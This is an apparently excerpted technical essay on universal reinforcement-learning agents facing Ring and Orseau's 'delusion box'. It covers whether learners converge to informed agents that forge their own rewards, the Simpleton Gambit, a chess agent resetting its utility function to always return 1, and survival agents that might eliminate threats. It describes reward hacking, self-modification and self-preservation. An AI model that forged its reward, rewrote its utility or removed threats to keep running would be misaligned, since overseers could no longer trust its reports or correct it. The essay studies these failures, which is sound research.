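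### Whether the learners converge

Ring and Orseau expect all four learners to converge to their informed variants, "as for AIXI". But Orseau had shown the year before that AIXI need not converge. Even the statements argued directly for the learner avoid this problem only by assuming that the learner has already explored enough for $P$ to be as high as the argument needs.

A learner that has not explored may never use the box. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.6, and a reward-seeking learner with $\gamma=0.5$ assigns probability 0.3 to the box existing. The box is then another untried arm, and the learner works honestly forever instead of trying it, whereas the informed agent deceives itself from the first step.

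The paper's Statement 5 is a counterexample. The environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and leaves it intact when the agent takes action 1. By the argument used against AIXI, the learner eventually stops taking action 0. If the environment changes afterwards so that only action 0 protects the agent, the learner never finds out. An informed survival agent would switch to action 0 at once. So even if the informed reward-seeker and the informed survival agent are equivalent, a learner of either kind may behave differently from both.

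For the knowledge-seeking agent, Orseau (2011) proves this expectation in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, showing that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Optimality here is in terms of the agent's own utility, so an informed knowledge-seeker that took over from the learner would soon have almost nothing more to gain than the learner would.

An agent that looks only one step ahead shows why this learner succeeds where AIXI fails. Suppose some action would lower $\rho(h)$ by $\delta$ in the true environment. Observations never contradict the true environment, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The agent therefore expects a drop of at least $w(\mu)\,\delta$ from this action, and at least as much from the action it chooses. But $\rho(h)$ can't fall below $w(\mu)$, so the actual drops shrink to zero, and the agent's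 predictions for the actions it takes become correct. The drop it expects must then also shrink to zero, and so must $\delta$, for every action.

AIXI can settle for a reward of 1/2 and learn nothing more. A knowledge-seeking agent gains only by ruling out environments, so it has no reason to settle while an action might still rule out many.

The proof doesn't extend to random environments. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, states the theorem for deterministic environments, with utility $-\rho(h)$ or $-\ln\rho(h)$, and notes that both versions can fail elsewhere. Each toss of a fair coin halves the history's prior probability, so the agent counts the toss as progress even if it already knows that the coin is fair.

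In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent might take noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He granted that one could well consider this "self-delusion". So although the agent was predicted to resist the delusion box, any source of noise could have a similar effect on it.

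A later version avoids this by maximising expected information gain, the measure that Inq uses to plan its expeditions. Orseau et al. show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It gains no information from tossing a coin it knows is fair, because the result leaves its posterior unchanged.

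Knowledge-seeking can also help a reward-seeking learner converge. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that Lattimore's BayesExp adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI. The component makes the agent explore, but the agent still seeks reward. If it finds a delusion box while exploring, it has the same reason as the informed agent to use the box.

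### Forecasting actions from values

The convergence theorems for learners such as BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq concern values, and a forecast of self-deception concerns actions. For the reward-seeking agent, the values are often enough. Suppose that the box is always available, and that honest work pays $\bar r$ per step. The informed agent's value is 1. A learner falls short of this by $1-\bar r$ on each step when it works, so if $f$ is the expected share of its discounted future that it spends working,

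$$G_t=(1-\bar r)\,f .$$

With a value gap of 0.01, the learner spends 2% of its discounted future working if work yields a reward of 0.5, and 10% if work yields 0.9. As the gap shrinks to zero, so does the share in both cases. This forecast is therefore most reliable for the learners with the best convergence guarantees. If work yielded 0.999, a gap of 0.001 would be compatible with honest work at every step.

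Designers can also deliberately prevent the convergence. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give the learner a prior that allows for a large negative reward $-L$, which never occurs in the true environment. Suppose working gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and the learner assigns probability 0.99 to the box giving 1 at every step and probability 0.01 to it giving $-L$ at every step. With $L=10$, the learner expects only $0.99-0.1=0.89$ per step from the box, so it keeps working. The informed agent knows that the penalty doesn't exist and uses the box.

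For the survival agent, convergence in value doesn't settle the more important question of whether the learner will leave others alone. If hiding and eliminating threats keep the agent's code intact equally well, they have the same value, so the informed agent might do one while the learner does the other. We could then predict that the learner will try to survive, but not which method it will use.

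The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite problem, because its utility differences are very small. In the example with weights of $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-1000}$, permanent use of the box would lower its utility by at most about one millionth of a unit. Strong asymptotic optimality still rules this out if the inner environment could reveal more within the horizon, since even a gap of a millionth must eventually disappear. But a theorem that allowed a small tolerance, like Kim and Lee's for AIQI, would not rule it out. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, using the box does not lower its utility at all.

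### Learners that change before they have learned

All these forecasts describe the long run, so they apply only if the learner's code survives until then. Suppose the learner needs 200 exploratory actions to learn its environment, and each carries a 1% risk that the environment replaces its code with the simpleton's. It then has only a 13% chance of finishing with its code intact. Exploration can destroy any learner in this way, but the informed agent avoids the risk here because it doesn't need to explore.

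The value gap may not reflect the change. If an informed agent had to run the simpleton's code, it could do no better than the simpleton, so the gap would be zero, as it is behind the wrong door. If the informed agent could run its own code, the gap could be large. Once the agent is part of the environment, we have to specify how much of the original agent an informed agent replaces.

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the companion to the delusion-box paper, Orseau and Ring (2011) study agents that can modify their own code in an environment that can read the code but not alter it. They introduce the "Simpleton Gambit" to test whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a higher reward than anything else would bring, but only if it first gives up its ability to choose any action except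 a default one.

A reward-seeking informed agent accepts if the offer is real. Suppose it normally receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the offer is 1 per step forever. It knows that the reward will arrive and that it will no longer need to choose well to get it. Someone forecasting from this agent would predict that intelligent reward-seekers eventually turn themselves into simpletons.

Suppose a learner assigns probability $q$ to the offer being real and expects nothing from a false offer. Accepting is then worth $q$ and declining is worth 0.5, so at $q=0.6$ it accepts. If the offer is false, the learner gets 0 at every later step and can't reconsider. An informed agent would have declined, and no further experience can make the learner act like it. LessWrong notes the same danger for an agent that mistakenly believes it faces the gambit. A mistake about the delusion box does less harm,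 since a learner that tries to use a nonexistent box loses one step and then resumes its task.

Knowing the environment isn't enough to decide correctly, because the agent must also predict itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguish a realistic calculation, in which a modified agent acts on its new code, from an ignorant one, in which it carries on as before. Suppose work pays 0.5 per step and $\gamma=0.9$. An offer pays 1 now, but in exchange the agent must adopt code that earns nothing afterwards. The realistic value of accepting is

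$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1,$$

so the agent declines. The ignorant value is $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$, so an agent that calculates this way accepts. An informed agent would make the same mistake if it planned ignorantly, even with a perfect description of the environment. The overwritable agents of the delusion-box paper use the realistic calculation.

Changes to the agent's goals raise a related problem. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and resets its utility function to always return 1. They prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. A chess-playing agent that meets both conditions leaves its utility function alone, because its future self would otherwise stop trying to win.

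These conditions don't protect against the delusion box. A reward-seeking agent's current utility function is the reward it observes, so it values a forged reward of 1 highly. The agent can therefore deceive itself without changing its code or its goal.

### What the reference agent knows

The informed prediction-seeker knows the true environment when it plans but not when it predicts. This choice also affects how we score a learner. Suppose a prediction-seeking learner has no delusion box, and all its actions lead to equally unpredictable observations. If it makes 1,000 errors, the informed variant makes the same 1,000 errors because both predict from the prior, so the learner's regret is 0. Its regret would be 1,000 against an agent that also used the true environment to predict.

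In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy finds the same effect with rewards that the agent can't see. In the simplest case, there are two buttons. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent never observes the reward. Each button is equally likely to be the good one, so the learner's expected reward is 1/2 per step whatever it does. An agent that knows which button is good earns 1 per step, so the learner's expected regret after $m$ steps is $m/2$.

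One might try to make such a problem ordinary by replacing each hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. This keeps the expected total of every policy the same, but the reference agent now behaves as if it knew how the environment's observations work without knowing the true reward. Both buttons are then worth 1/2, so the reference agent, like the learner, earns 1/2, and the learner's regret is 0.

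The learner behaves the same way under both benchmarks. A regret of 0 here means only that the benchmark agent lacks the same information as the learner. A regret of $m/2$ correctly records a loss, but no learner could avoid it, since no observation distinguishes the two worlds. Kosoy therefore keeps the fully informed reference agent and restricts the rewards. The agent need not see its reward at each step, but it must be able to estimate it through an experiment, possibly with some loss of reward. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a class of such problems without traps.

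This approach suggests that reward in a world with a delusion box could instead be defined as what the agent would see if it set the box to pass everything through. An agent with this reward gains nothing by forging its observations, and a fully informed reference agent does the real task. Unlike the reference agent, which already knows how well it is doing, the learner has to look from time to time to find out.

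Which agent has regret depends on which reward is used to measure it. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, and another agent leaves the work undone and forges a reward of 1. The honest worker has a regret of 0.1 per step and the forger has none if regret is measured by the observed reward. If it is measured by the reward they would observe with the box passing everything through unchanged, the forger has a regret of 0.9 per step and the worker has none. Redefining the reward this way works only if the agent can turn off the distortion. If every observation passed through a box that the agent could not reset, the true reward would be as hidden as it is with the two buttons, and no learner could be sure of approaching the performance of an agent that knew it.
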